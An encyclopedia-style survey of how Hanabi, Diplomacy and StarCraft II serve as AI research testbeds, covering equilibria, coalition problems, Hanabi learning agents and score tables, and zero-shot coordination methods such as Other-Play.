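# Hanabi, Diplomacy and StarCraft II as tests of cooperation and competition in AI

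## What these games add to two-player poker

Hanabi, Diplomacy and StarCraft II are commercial games that AI researchers use to test how well a program acts when the outcome also depends on others. Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own and share a score. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling one power, fight and bargain for control of Europe. StarCraft II is a video game in which the sides gather resources, build armies and fight, all without taking turns.

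Most of this research dates from the late 2010s onward, when programs were overtaking the best human players at Go and poker. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. According to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020), experts at the time thought that level of play was at least ten years away. Libratus beat professionals at two-player poker in 2017, and its successor Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Noam Brown, who built Pluribus with Tuomas Sandholm, called this "the final milestone" for poker and said the work would move on to more complex games with many players.

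Researchers chose these games for different reasons. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi because players who cooperate with hidden cards have to reason about what their partners believe and intend. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) made the case for contests among more than two rivals, where success often depends on an alliance with someone who has a reason to break it. StarCraft II offered a much larger game than poker, played in real time. Researchers also had a practical motive, because contests with one winner and one loser are common in recreation but very rare in real life, as Facebook AI (2019) said when presenting Pluribus.

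### Policies, equilibria and self-play

A player has imperfect information when they must act without knowing something relevant, such as an opponent's cards, the location of unseen enemy units, or the orders rivals are writing at the same time. Chess and Go have perfect information because both players see the whole board and take turns. In poker, the value of a bet depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other cards. Occasional bluffs make money, but a player who always bluffs loses money because opponents learn to call. Facebook AI points out that a good chess move, by contrast, is good however often someone plays it.

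For this reason, the theory focuses on policies more than on single moves. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of taking each action, in every situation a player may observe. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is a policy, and so is "play each move with probability one third". A best response is the policy that scores highest against the other players' given policies. For example, the best response to "always play rock" is "always play paper".

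A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, write the condition as

V_i(π) ≥ V_i(π′_i, π_−i) for every player i and every alternative policy π′_i,

where V_i is player i's expected score, π is the full set of policies, and π_−i is the policies of everybody except i. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal chances. The word "alone" matters a good deal in what follows, because the definition leaves open whether two players could gain by changing together.

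Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. In training, the agent typically starts with random play, learns which actions would have scored better against its own earlier versions, and chooses them more often. Pluribus computed the core of its strategy this way in eight days on a single 64-core server, without using records of human play.

### Why a contest between two is a special case

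A game is zero-sum if whatever one side gains the other side loses. Two-player poker is zero-sum, as are chess and Go. For finite games of this kind with two players the minimax theorem holds, which Hughes and colleagues give as

max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = V.

Here x and y are the two players' policies, A is the table of payoffs to the first player, and V is a number called the value of the game. The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee against the best reply. The right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold the first. The two sides are equal by the theorem, and two useful properties follow.

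In two-player poker, a player who follows an equilibrium policy is guaranteed at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. If the rules favour neither seat, or the players alternate seats, that value is zero and the player cannot lose in the long run, as Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in their paper on Pluribus.

The second is that equilibria are interchangeable. Suppose two people solve the same game separately and find different equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′). If x plays against y′, the first player gets exactly V, because x secures at least V and y′ allows at most V. Neither side can improve on this, so (x, y′) is also an equilibrium. Nash noted in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) that any two equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs, and that this need not hold in general.

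These properties make self-play safe in two-player poker. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, and in a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium provides the guarantee. A program trained only against itself can therefore play a human champion without its designers knowing anything about how the champion plays. However, the policy does not seek out an opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. This matters less in poker, because an opponent who makes poor bets against an equilibrium policy loses money anyway.

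Two-player zero-sum games are also convenient for researchers. Hughes and colleagues note that results against a human expert give a clear measure of progress, and that games can be roughly ranked in difficulty by their size. Equilibria are much easier to find in these games. Brown and Sandholm reported in 2019 that there was no known polynomial-time algorithm for finding one in two-player games that are not zero-sum.

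### Two drivers on one road

Outside this special case, both properties can fail, even between two players who want the same thing. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road must each keep left or right without knowing what the other will do. If they make the same choice, they pass safely and score 1 each; otherwise they collide and score 0.

When two drivers meet on a road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. If one driver comes from a country that keeps left and the other from a country that keeps right, each follows a policy from an equilibrium, but they crash. The equilibria are therefore not interchangeable. If passing safely is worth 1 and crashing is worth 0, keeping left guarantees only 0, because the result depends on the other driver. The most a driver can guarantee is an average of one half, by tossing a coin to choose a side, whereas either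 shared habit would give both drivers 1.

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) produced the same failure with learning agents. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination reached and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. Across 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Agents did well among those they had trained with and worse when moved into a group with the opposite habit. In another test, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks was the goal, using any of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and speakers and listeners from separate runs could not communicate. Longer training would not have helped, because each code already worked for the pair that had developed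 it.

The difficulty in Hanabi lies in conventions, which are shared ways of interpreting actions that the rules do not fix. One group may take a hint about a red card to mean "play it", while another takes it to mean "keep it". Bard and colleagues stress that the value of a policy depends critically on the teammates' policies. A team can also agree on an equilibrium and still do badly. If no one uses actions to convey information, players gain nothing by looking for it, and a player who starts to convey it gains nothing because the others aren't looking. No player can fix this alone, so a learning method that improves one agent at a time may have great trouble escaping it.

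### Three voters and 300 to share

A different failure appears when a third player joins and two can combine against the other. In *Coalitional Games*, a set of lecture notes by Narahari (2012), three players divide 300 by majority vote. Each proposes a division without seeing the others. If at least two proposals are identical, that division takes effect, and otherwise everybody gets 0.

Suppose all three propose (100, 100, 100). This is an equilibrium, because a player who changes alone still leaves two matching proposals. But players 1 and 2 can agree to propose (150, 150, 0). Player 3, who now gets nothing, can win over player 2 with (0, 225, 75). Player 1 then gets nothing, and can win over player 3 with (113, 0, 187). Each of these divisions is also an equilibrium if all three propose it, but some pair would always gain by changing together.

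The bargaining has no natural end because some pair of players can always gain by breaking away. To prevent this, each of the three pairs would already have to hold 300 between them. Those requirements add up to 900, which counts each player twice, so the players would need 450 in all, but there are only 300. *The Core* (Narahari, 2012) calls this result an "empty core", meaning that no division is proof against every possible coalition.

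An equilibrium policy does not protect a player here, because someone who keeps proposing equal shares gets 0 as soon as the other two agree on a different split. Nash (1951) deliberately excluded alliances in *Non-Cooperative Games* by assuming that each participant acts independently.

The voting game is not strictly zero-sum, since the 300 disappears if no two players agree. Hughes and colleagues found a similar problem in a game where the total is fixed. In their game, Matching, three players each pick one of two actions and share a prize of 1. If all pick the same action, they get a third each. If one differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the two get half each. When one player always repeats the same action, the other two would do best to pick the opposite action together, but whoever switches alone gets nothing. Two agents that learned separately, each for its own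 reward, ended up copying the third player and getting a third each, unless they started out already allied. Among 1,000 randomly generated three-player games, 54% contained a dilemma of this kind for some fixed policy of the third player.

Equilibrium methods can work with more than two players, but they can also fail. Brown and Sandholm's example of failure is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space the players evenly, so players who each work out an equilibrium separately will probably not end up evenly spaced. Pluribus had no theoretical guarantee of doing well at six-player poker, yet it beat professionals over 10,000 hands by about 5 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet). *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for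 a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) reports that an agent with an exact equilibrium policy also did well in three-player Kuhn poker, a miniature form of the game, though that is evidence from one small game. Facebook AI plausibly attributes Pluribus's success to poker players having little opportunity to communicate and collude. If that is right, the number of players matters less than their opportunities to act together, which are plentiful in Diplomacy.

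### The games side by side

The table compares two-player poker with the three games. The row for StarCraft II describes the matches of AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for that game. In "no-press" Diplomacy, players cannot send messages, and in "full-press" Diplomacy, they can freely send private messages.

| Game | Players | Payoffs | What is hidden | Timing | Channels of communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
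| Two-player poker | 2 | Zero-sum | The opponent's cards and the cards still to come | Turns | None apart from the bets |
| Hanabi | 2 to 5 | One shared score, at most 25 | A player's own cards and the order of the deck | Turns | A limited supply of hints, and what players infer from one another's actions |
| Diplomacy | 7 | Zero-sum over all seven, with room for alliances | The orders others are writing; in full-press, also messages between other players | Simultaneous orders | No-press: orders only; full-press: private messages as well |
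| StarCraft II (AlphaStar's matches) | 2 | Zero-sum | Enemy units and buildings out of sight | Real time | None of importance |

StarCraft II is the closest of the three to poker, because AlphaStar's matches were one against one and zero-sum. Brown and Sandholm accordingly list the game with Go, backgammon and two-player poker. In *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) count the agent AlphaStar among the landmarks of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. That label describes its training, where it learned first from human games and then from play within a pool of other agents. In principle, an equilibrium policy would give the same protection as in poker, but it is hard to find one in a game this large, played in real time, where strategies beat one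 another in cycles as in rock, paper, scissors. An agent that learns only to beat its latest opponent may keep cycling through the same strategies.

Diplomacy also differs from poker in that every player can see every piece on the board. The only hidden information is the orders that the other players are writing for the same turn and, in full-press games, what they have told one another in private. In this sense, no-press Diplomacy is more like rock-paper-scissors than a card game, and Bakhtin and colleagues note that players typically have to randomise to avoid being predictable. It is a far larger game than rock-paper-scissors, though, and one player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions on a turn.

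Diplomacy also seems to combine the voters' problem with the drivers'. Bakhtin and colleagues found that one agent trained purely through self-play underperformed among six that had learned from human games, and that one agent that had learned from human games did extremely badly among six trained purely through self-play. They took this as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has several incompatible equilibria, and as a sign that self-play alone may not be enough to reach superhuman play.

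## Hanabi: how hints carry meaning and how agents learn the game

Hanabi players have to coordinate, but they share one score, so they gain nothing by betraying a partner. Antoine Bauza designed the game, which won the Spiel des Jahres, a major board game prize, in 2013.

### The rules and the limit on hints

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards in games of two or three players and four cards in larger games. Players hold their cards facing outward.

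On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all of one partner's cards that match it. At least one card must match. Each hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token, though the team can never have more than eight. A played card goes on its stack if it is the next one in its colour. If it isn't, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Completing a stack also recovers a token.

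The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life. If the deck runs out first, each player takes one more turn and then the game ends. The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. A team that loses all three lives scores 0, though some researchers count the points it had made by then.

Bard and colleagues calculated that these rules allow two players at most 29 hints. The stacks use 25 of the 50 cards, which leaves 25 to discard. When the deck runs out, two players still hold 10 cards. They can play at most two of these on their last turns, so they can't discard at least eight of the spare cards for a usable token. That leaves 17 useful discards. Players also have eight tokens at the start and gain four from completed stacks (the fifth stack ends the game), so the total is 17 + 8 + 4 = 29. By the same arithmetic, five players, who hold 20 cards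 at the end, can give at most 22 hints.

Fully identifying a card normally takes two hints, one for its colour and one for its rank, so identifying 25 cards one at a time would take 50 hints. One hint can describe several cards, but there are still too few hint tokens to identify all 25 this way. Players also need some facts sooner than others. Early in the game, telling a partner about a single 1 is more useful than telling them about four blue cards, because they can play the 1 immediately.

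### What a hint implies

Players make up the shortfall by inferring more from a hint than its literal content. Bard and colleagues illustrate this with a four-player game in which Player 0 is about to act, followed by Players 1, 2 and 3. The yellow stack is at 2, the white stack is at 1, and the red and blue stacks are empty. Both green 2s are in the discard pile. Player 1's cards include a red 1 and a yellow 1, and Player 2's include a blue 1, a red 2 and a yellow 3.

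Player 0 wants Player 1 to play the red 1. Player 1 also holds a yellow 1, which is now useless, and a hint about 1s would point to both cards, so Player 0 points out the red card instead. The hint itself only identifies the card as red, so it might not be playable. But Player 1 can see that Player 2 has a blue 1, and that Player 0 passed up the chance to point it out. Player 0 would have little reason to use a hint token on a red card that couldn't be played yet, so the card is probably the red 1. Player 1 may also infer from the choice of colour over rank that another of their own cards is a 1 that the team doesn't need.

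A more advanced move, the finesse, can get two cards onto the stacks with one hint token. In the same position, Player 0 tells Player 2, "You have a 2." By the reasoning above, Player 2 will assume it is the playable white 2 and play it next turn. The card is actually the red 2, and playing it onto an empty stack would lose the team a life. Player 1 can foresee this and acts before Player 2. Player 0's hint makes sense only if Player 1 holds the red 1 in a predictable position, such as the most recently drawn card. Player 1 therefore plays that card without having received a hint about it, and Player 2 can then play the red 2 on top.

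A discard can carry meaning in the same way. *A Cooperative Benchmark*, a blog post that introduced the researchers' Hanabi software, gives the example of a teammate who knowingly throws away a valuable red 2. This probably means that their partner holds the other one.

Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners signal playable cards in their first game and play cards they can only partly identify. They take this as a sign that theory of mind, meaning reasoning about what others know, believe and intend, is central to how people learn Hanabi, though they concede that it is hard to quantify.

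### A code that needs no reasoning about intentions

However, good scores do not require such reasoning. In *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display*, Cox, De Silva and colleagues (2015) adapted a solution to a hat puzzle to Hanabi. In the puzzle, five people each wear a red or a blue hat, chosen at random, and can see every hat except their own. They guess their own colours aloud, one after another. The first person says "blue" if they see an odd number of blue hats and "red" if they see an even number. Each of the other four can then work out their own colour from that answer and the number of blue hats they see, leaving out the first person's. The first guess is right half the time and the other four are always right, so the group averages 4.5 correct guesses, compared with 2.5 for random guessing.

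In five-player Hanabi, each player's hand takes the place of the hat. Fixed rules give each hand a number from 0 to 7. The numbers 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard" for the same cards in the same order. A player can also give eight kinds of hint, by choosing one of four partners and naming either a rank or a colour. Rank hints to the four partners, in order from the left, stand for 0 to 3, and colour hints stand for 4 to 7. The player giving the hint adds up the four partners' numbers, divides by 8 and gives the hint that stands for the remainder.

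Suppose the partners' numbers are 0, 4, 0 and 2. The total is 6, so the player gives a colour hint to the third partner to the left. The partner whose number is 2 can see the other three hands and knows that their numbers add up to 4. Subtracting 4 from 6 leaves 2, which means "play your third card". All four partners can decode their own instructions from this one hint, whichever colour the player names.

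Over a million simulated games, this strategy averaged 23.00 points. One weakness is that a hint can lead two players to play identical cards, such as two red 2s. A more elaborate version uses the eight values to narrow down a card's identity, so that two hints always determine it unless the card is already useless. This version averaged 24.68 and reached 25 in more than 75% of games. Simulated players who cheated by looking at their own cards but otherwise followed the same rules averaged 24.87. No strategy can average 25, because some shuffles, such as one with all fifteen 1s at the bottom of the deck, make a perfect score impossible.

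WTFWThat, a later program based on the more elaborate version, works with any number of players. Bard and colleagues report that it averaged 24.20, 24.83 and 24.89 points with three, four and five players, but only 19.45 with two, where there are fewer hints to choose from and only one partner to inform. Lerer, Hu and colleagues note in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (2019) that people consider such codes somewhat against the spirit of the game. A player using one never asks why a partner chose a hint, so a high score among partners who share a code is not on its own evidence that they reason about one another's intentions.

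### The first learning agents

In 2019, Bard and colleagues released the Hanabi Learning Environment, free software for training and testing agents. Each turn, it gives the agent a description of everything the player could know, including what earlier hints established about each card. The agent does not have to remember the hints, so the environment tests communication more than memory. The researchers proposed two training settings, one limited to 100 million turns and one with no limit.

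*A Cooperative Benchmark* tests one baseline agent under each training budget. Rainbow, trained for 100 million turns, takes in the current description and the last action, estimates the future score for each legal action and picks the one with the highest estimate. It learns through Q-learning, which corrects these estimates based on what happens next. The Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent, or ACHA, adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly, and its neural network carries information forward from earlier turns. ACHA trained for 20 billion turns, or roughly 300 million games according to the paper.

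Rainbow averaged 20.64, 18.71, 18.00 and 15.26 points with two, three, four and five players. ACHA averaged 22.73, 20.24, 21.57 and 16.80. SmartBot, a hand-written program, outscored both at every number of players. When the researchers trained ACHA 50 times on the two-player game, about a third of the runs ended below 15 points and seemed to have stopped improving, so more training would not necessarily have helped. Successful runs often settled on different conventions, and agents from separate runs scored close to zero when they played together.

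### Why a random try misjudges a new signal

Learning agents usually explore by occasionally taking a random action and seeing whether the score improves. This works badly for inventing signals, because a partner who doesn't expect a new meaning will miss it. An agent that tries hinting "red" to mean "play your newest card" wastes a hint token and learns to avoid the hint, even if it would have been a good convention.

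The meaning of a signal also depends on when else the agent would send it. If an agent hints "red" in many unrelated situations, its partner can conclude little from the hint. Bard and colleagues argue that an agent exploring one action at a time can therefore misjudge a signal. To test the signal fairly, the agent would have to change how it acts across a whole range of situations, and its partner would have to change how it responds.

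Random actions also weaken signals that already work, as Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed. Suppose a partner acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. After seeing the partner take action a, a player should update their belief in a possible history h of the game, including the hidden cards, as follows:

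P(h | a) ∝ [(1 − ε) · I(h, a) + ε/n] · B(h).

Here B(h) is the probability the player gave to h beforehand, n is the number of available actions, and I(h, a) is 1 if a is the action the partner would rate highest in h and 0 otherwise. If ε is zero, the action rules out every history in which the partner would have preferred another action, but if ε is above zero, all of those histories keep some probability.

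The effect is large for rare signals. Suppose a partner would choose a certain hint only in a situation that has a 1% chance of arising. If the partner never acts at random, the hint makes that situation certain. If the partner acts at random 10% of the time and has 20 actions to choose from, the hint raises the probability to only about 65%.

### Exploring whole rules: the Bayesian Action Decoder

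In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Foerster, Song and colleagues had an agent explore whole rules for acting instead of single actions. The agent starts from what everybody can see, such as hints, played cards and discards, and from a public belief, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden cards. The public belief is based only on this shared information, so both players can compute it separately and get the same result.

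In a two-player game, only the acting player can see the partner's hand. On each turn, a neural network uses the shared information to choose a rule that assigns an action to every hand the partner might hold. The acting player then takes the action assigned to the partner's actual hand. Both players know the rule, so they can eliminate every hand to which it assigns a different action. This gives them the public belief for the next turn. For instance, if the rule assigns "hint red" only to hands whose newest card is playable, the partner can infer from a red hint that their newest card is playable.

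During training, the agent tries different rules at random, but both players use the same random numbers, so they always know which rule applies and their actions remain informative. The calculation has to be approximate because there are about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands at the start of a game. The agent stores separate probabilities for each card and updates them by sampling thousands of hands and keeping those that fit the observed action.

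The Bayesian Action Decoder was tested only with two players. It averaged 24.17 points if lost games keep their points and 23.92 if they count as 0. When lost games keep their points, two simpler agents without the belief update averaged 23.62 and 23.92, so the update added 0.25 to 0.55 points. The agent also developed a convention that people can follow. After a hint of "red" or "yellow", the partner played its newest card more than 80% of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information came from conventions and the rest from literal hints and card counting.

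### Showing the intended action: the Simplified Action Decoder

Hu and Foerster found a simpler way to keep actions informative during training. Their agent still explores with random actions, but its partner also sees which action the agent rated highest. In the formula above, this removes the terms that depend on ε. The partner needs this extra information only in training, because afterwards the agent stops exploring and always takes the action it rates highest.

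The agent's network takes in this extra input and the history of what the player has seen, and estimates the value of each action. Training adds the players' estimates together to get a value for the whole team. Hu and Foerster first tried the method on a small game in which two players each receive one of two cards, and the second player sees the first player's action before choosing. The players can always get 8 points without communicating, or 10 if the first player's action reveals that player's card. Ordinary Q-learning averaged about 9.5, and adding the extra input raised this to 9.97.

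In Hanabi, the best of 13 training runs averaged 24.01, 23.93, 23.81 and 23.01 with two, three, four and five players. These scores are far above ACHA's, but most of the gain came from parts of the training set-up other than the extra input. Without that input, the same set-up scored 23.96, 23.99, 23.79 and 21.80, so the input made a large difference only with five players. Having the agent also predict hidden features of the game raised the two-player score to 24.08 but lowered the scores with more players.

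### Searching from an agreed policy

The agents described so far do all their learning before the game. Lerer and colleagues developed SPARTA, a method that adds calculation during play. It starts from a blueprint, a policy that all the players know and have agreed to follow. The blueprint can come from training or from a hand-written program.

In the simplest version, one player searches and the others follow the blueprint. The searching player keeps a list of the hands they might hold, with a probability for each. When a partner acts, the player works out what that partner would have done under the blueprint for each hand on the list, and deletes the hands that don't match the partner's actual move. On their own turn, the player draws possible hands from the list and simulates the rest of the game after each legal action, with everyone following the blueprint. The player then chooses the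 action with the highest average score if it beats the blueprint's action by more than 0.05 points, and otherwise follows the blueprint.

Lerer and colleagues proved a limit on how much search can lower the expected score:

V_search − V_blueprint ≥ −2TΔ|A| / √N,

where T is the maximum length of the game, Δ is the range of possible rewards, |A| is the number of actions and N is the number of simulations per move. As N grows, the possible loss shrinks towards zero.

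This guarantee fails if two players search independently, because each wrongly assumes that the other is following the blueprint. With SmartBot as the blueprint, two-player teams averaged 22.99 without search and 24.21 with one player searching. When both players searched independently and departed from the blueprint for any gain, the average fell to about 14. To search together safely, each player must repeat the other's calculation for every hand the other might have seen, using the same random numbers. There can be almost 10 million such hands early in the game, so the players postpone this work until later moves have shortened the list.

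With agents trained by Hu and Foerster's methods as the blueprint, search by one player raised the scores to 24.53, 24.61, 24.49 and 23.91 with two, three, four and five players. Joint search raised the two-player score to 24.61, with 75.5% perfect games, but it required much more computation. With SmartBot as the blueprint, a game took about 90 core-hours with joint search, compared with two when one player searched. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) points out that looking two moves ahead, one by each player, would mean comparing about 20²⁰ joint policies. The paper's alternative, continuing to train the policy during the game, raised the two-player score only to 24.62.

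Facebook AI (2019) announced SPARTA as the first agent to exceed elite human play, in the judgement of experienced players. The evidence is fairly thin, because Lerer and colleagues found no reliable statistics on top players. They relied on conversations with very experienced players, who guessed that the best might get perfect scores in 60% to 70% of two-player games.

### Ordinary training catches up

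In 2022, *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* still listed agents with search as the best at every number of players. Since then, ordinary training has overtaken most of these methods. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) used independent PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions that led to better results than expected, and PPO limits how far each update can change the policy. The paper's agents use no public belief, extra input from partners or search, yet they average more than 24 points when playing with copies of themselves at every number of players.

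*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, whose basic Hanabi policies each took two days to train on a single graphics processor. *Field-Time Transformers* (Fan and Farina, 2026) has since reported higher scores, using a neural network that keeps a separate record of events for each colour and each rank. Earlier agents usually compressed the whole history into one summary. The new network passed Ataraxos's basic two-player score of 24.45 after about 790 million turns of training, whereas ACHA reached only 22.73 after 20 billion. After the full 10.5 billion turns, it played perfectly in 85% of two-player games, compared with 73% for a conventional network trained in the same way with similar computing power. Ordinary training can therefore reach near-perfect scores even though exploring new signals is difficult.

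The table gives average scores for teams whose members all use the same program.

| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written) | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 | Bard and colleagues |
| WTFWThat (hat code) | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 | Bard and colleagues |
| ACHA | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 | Bard and colleagues |
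| Bayesian Action Decoder | 23.92 | – | – | – | Bard and colleagues |
| Simplified Action Decoder | 24.01 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 23.01 | Hu and Foerster |
| SPARTA, one player searching | 24.53 | 24.61 | 24.49 | 23.91 | Lerer and colleagues |
| Ataraxos, without search | 24.45 | 24.61 | 24.47 | 23.49 | Fan and Farina |
| Independent PPO | 24.51 | 24.76 | 24.59 | 24.09 | Fan and Farina |
| Field-Time Transformer | 24.78 | 24.96 | 24.95 | 24.86 | Fan and Farina |

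Fan and Farina write that their scores exceed every published result they know of, but the hat code does slightly better in games with more players. With five players, WTFWThat averages 24.89 even without search. When Lerer and colleagues added search by one player, its average rose to 24.96 with four players and 24.94 with five.

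## Cooperating with a partner never met before

Near-perfect Hanabi scores come from teams whose members all use the same program, so they don't show how well an agent would play with a partner from elsewhere. When the early learning agents from separate training runs were paired, they scored close to zero. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) turned this failure into a research problem. Several designers build agents for the same cooperative game. They may agree on a learning method, but each trains alone, and the agents first meet when they are tested. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well at that first meeting, without having practiced together. Self-driving cars from different firms need this ability because they meet in unfamiliar traffic situations every day.

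### Self-play and cross-play scores

In a two-player game, a training run produces two policies, one for each seat. Let A₁ and A₂ be the policies from run A, and let J(x, y) be the average score when the first player follows x and the second follows y. The self-play score of run A is

SP(A) = J(A₁, A₂).

The cross-play score of runs A and B is the average over the two ways of mixing them:

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

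With more than two players, each player comes from a different training run, and scores are averaged over every way of assigning the seats. If the runs use the same algorithm and differ only in their random seeds, the test is called inter-seed cross-play. It is easy to run, and agents that fail it are unlikely to cooperate with anyone else, but passing it does not guarantee success with people or with other kinds of agents.

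A small game in *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) shows why the two scores can differ. In the version that Forkel and colleagues use, Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 3 points to reveal the pet to Bob, or end the game for 1 point. If she doesn't end it, Bob can take 1 point without guessing, or guess the pet and score 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong.

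In one example game, Alice knows whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is from her signal, "on" or "off". If both use "on" for cat and "off" for dog, they earn 10. The opposite code works equally well. But if Alice uses one code and Bob the other, every guess is wrong and they get −10. Alice can instead reveal the pet, so that Bob needs no code. They then earn 7, because 3 is deducted for revealing it.

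A cross-play matrix shows every pairing, with rows for the run that supplies the first player and columns for the run that supplies the second. In this example, runs A and B have learned opposite codes. In run C, Alice reveals the pet, and Bob declines to guess if he sees only the light. Every run's Bob guesses correctly when he can see the pet.

| | Bob from run A | Bob from run B | Bob from run C |
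|---|---|---|---|
| Alice from run A ("on" means cat) | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| Alice from run B ("on" means dog) | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| Alice from run C (reveals the pet) | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other cells hold the scores of agents paired for the first time. For example, XP(A, B) is −10, and XP(A, C) is ½ (1 + 7) = 4. A designer who looked only at the diagonal would prefer a code to revealing the pet. But if separate runs settle on each code equally often, agents that use codes average 0 with a new partner, while agents that reveal the pet average 7. When Hu and colleagues (2021) trained ten self-play agents on their version of the game, the matrix was a checkerboard of 10s and −10s.

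### Other-Play: training with relabelled partners

Swapping "cat" and "dog" everywhere in the game, including in Bob's guesses, turns one of the two codes into the other but leaves the rules and payoffs the same. A relabelling that leaves the game unchanged is called a symmetry. Nothing in the rules favours one of two policies related by a symmetry, so a designer can't predict which one a partner's training run will produce.

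Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues (2020) proposed, therefore trains an agent to do well with every relabelled version of its partner. It maximises

J_OP(x, y) = E_φ∼Φ [J(x, φ(y))],

where Φ is the set of symmetries, φ(y) is the partner's policy after the relabelling φ, and E is the average over all symmetries with equal weight. In the cat-and-dog game, the partner's labels are swapped half the time, so either code averages ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. Revealing the pet earns 7 with or without the swap, so Other-Play selects it.

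Other-Play can lead to a choice that self-play would never make. Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but partners from separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one both players can single out without labels.

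At the start of every training game, the software shuffles the labels separately for each player, and any self-play algorithm can then run as usual. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. The agent can't learn that "red" means "play your newest card" while "blue" means "discard it", because one player's red may be the other's blue.

Hu and colleagues (2020) added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder and trained 12 two-player agents with each method, using four network designs and three random starts. Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely changed the self-play score, which was 23.97 without it. Training the agents to also predict whether each of their cards was playable or safe to discard helped even more, raising cross-play to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

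Shuffling the colours doesn't eliminate private codes that treat all colours alike. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". A partner who hasn't learned this rule will misread the hint.

### Unknown symmetries and incompatible optima

Other-Play also requires the designers to know the symmetries in advance, and finding them is computationally hard in a complicated game. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) had agents learn them instead. Each agent first trains several self-play policies. It then searches for transformations of observations and actions that turn these good policies into others with about the same score. These transformations don't have to leave the rules of the game unchanged, so they can also link conventions that are not mirror images of each other.

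In two-player Hanabi, independent PPO alone had a cross-play score of 4.02. Adding Other-Play with all 120 colour permutations raised the score to 8.61, while adding 11 learned transformations instead raised it to 21.64. Hu and colleagues reached 22.07 with Other-Play, which suggests that its benefit depends heavily on the base algorithm.

Even with the right symmetries, Other-Play can have several optimal solutions that don't work when paired with each other. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two levers and two rounds. Players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and they see each other's choice after the first round. Because they can't tell the levers apart, both must choose at random in the first round. If their choices match, they can coordinate in the second round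 by both repeating their choice or by both switching.

Either rule averages 0.5 points when both players follow it. The first round is worth 0 on average, but half the time the players match, which guarantees them a point in the second. If one player repeats and the other switches, every first-round match leads to a mismatch, and the average falls to −0.5. Relabelling the levers doesn't help, because "the same lever as before" means the same lever whatever its label. Treutlein and colleagues found that separate Other-Play runs learned both rules equally often. They suggest that ties of this kind, and not just imperfect training, may explain the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play when Hu and colleagues used basic Other-Play in Hanabi.

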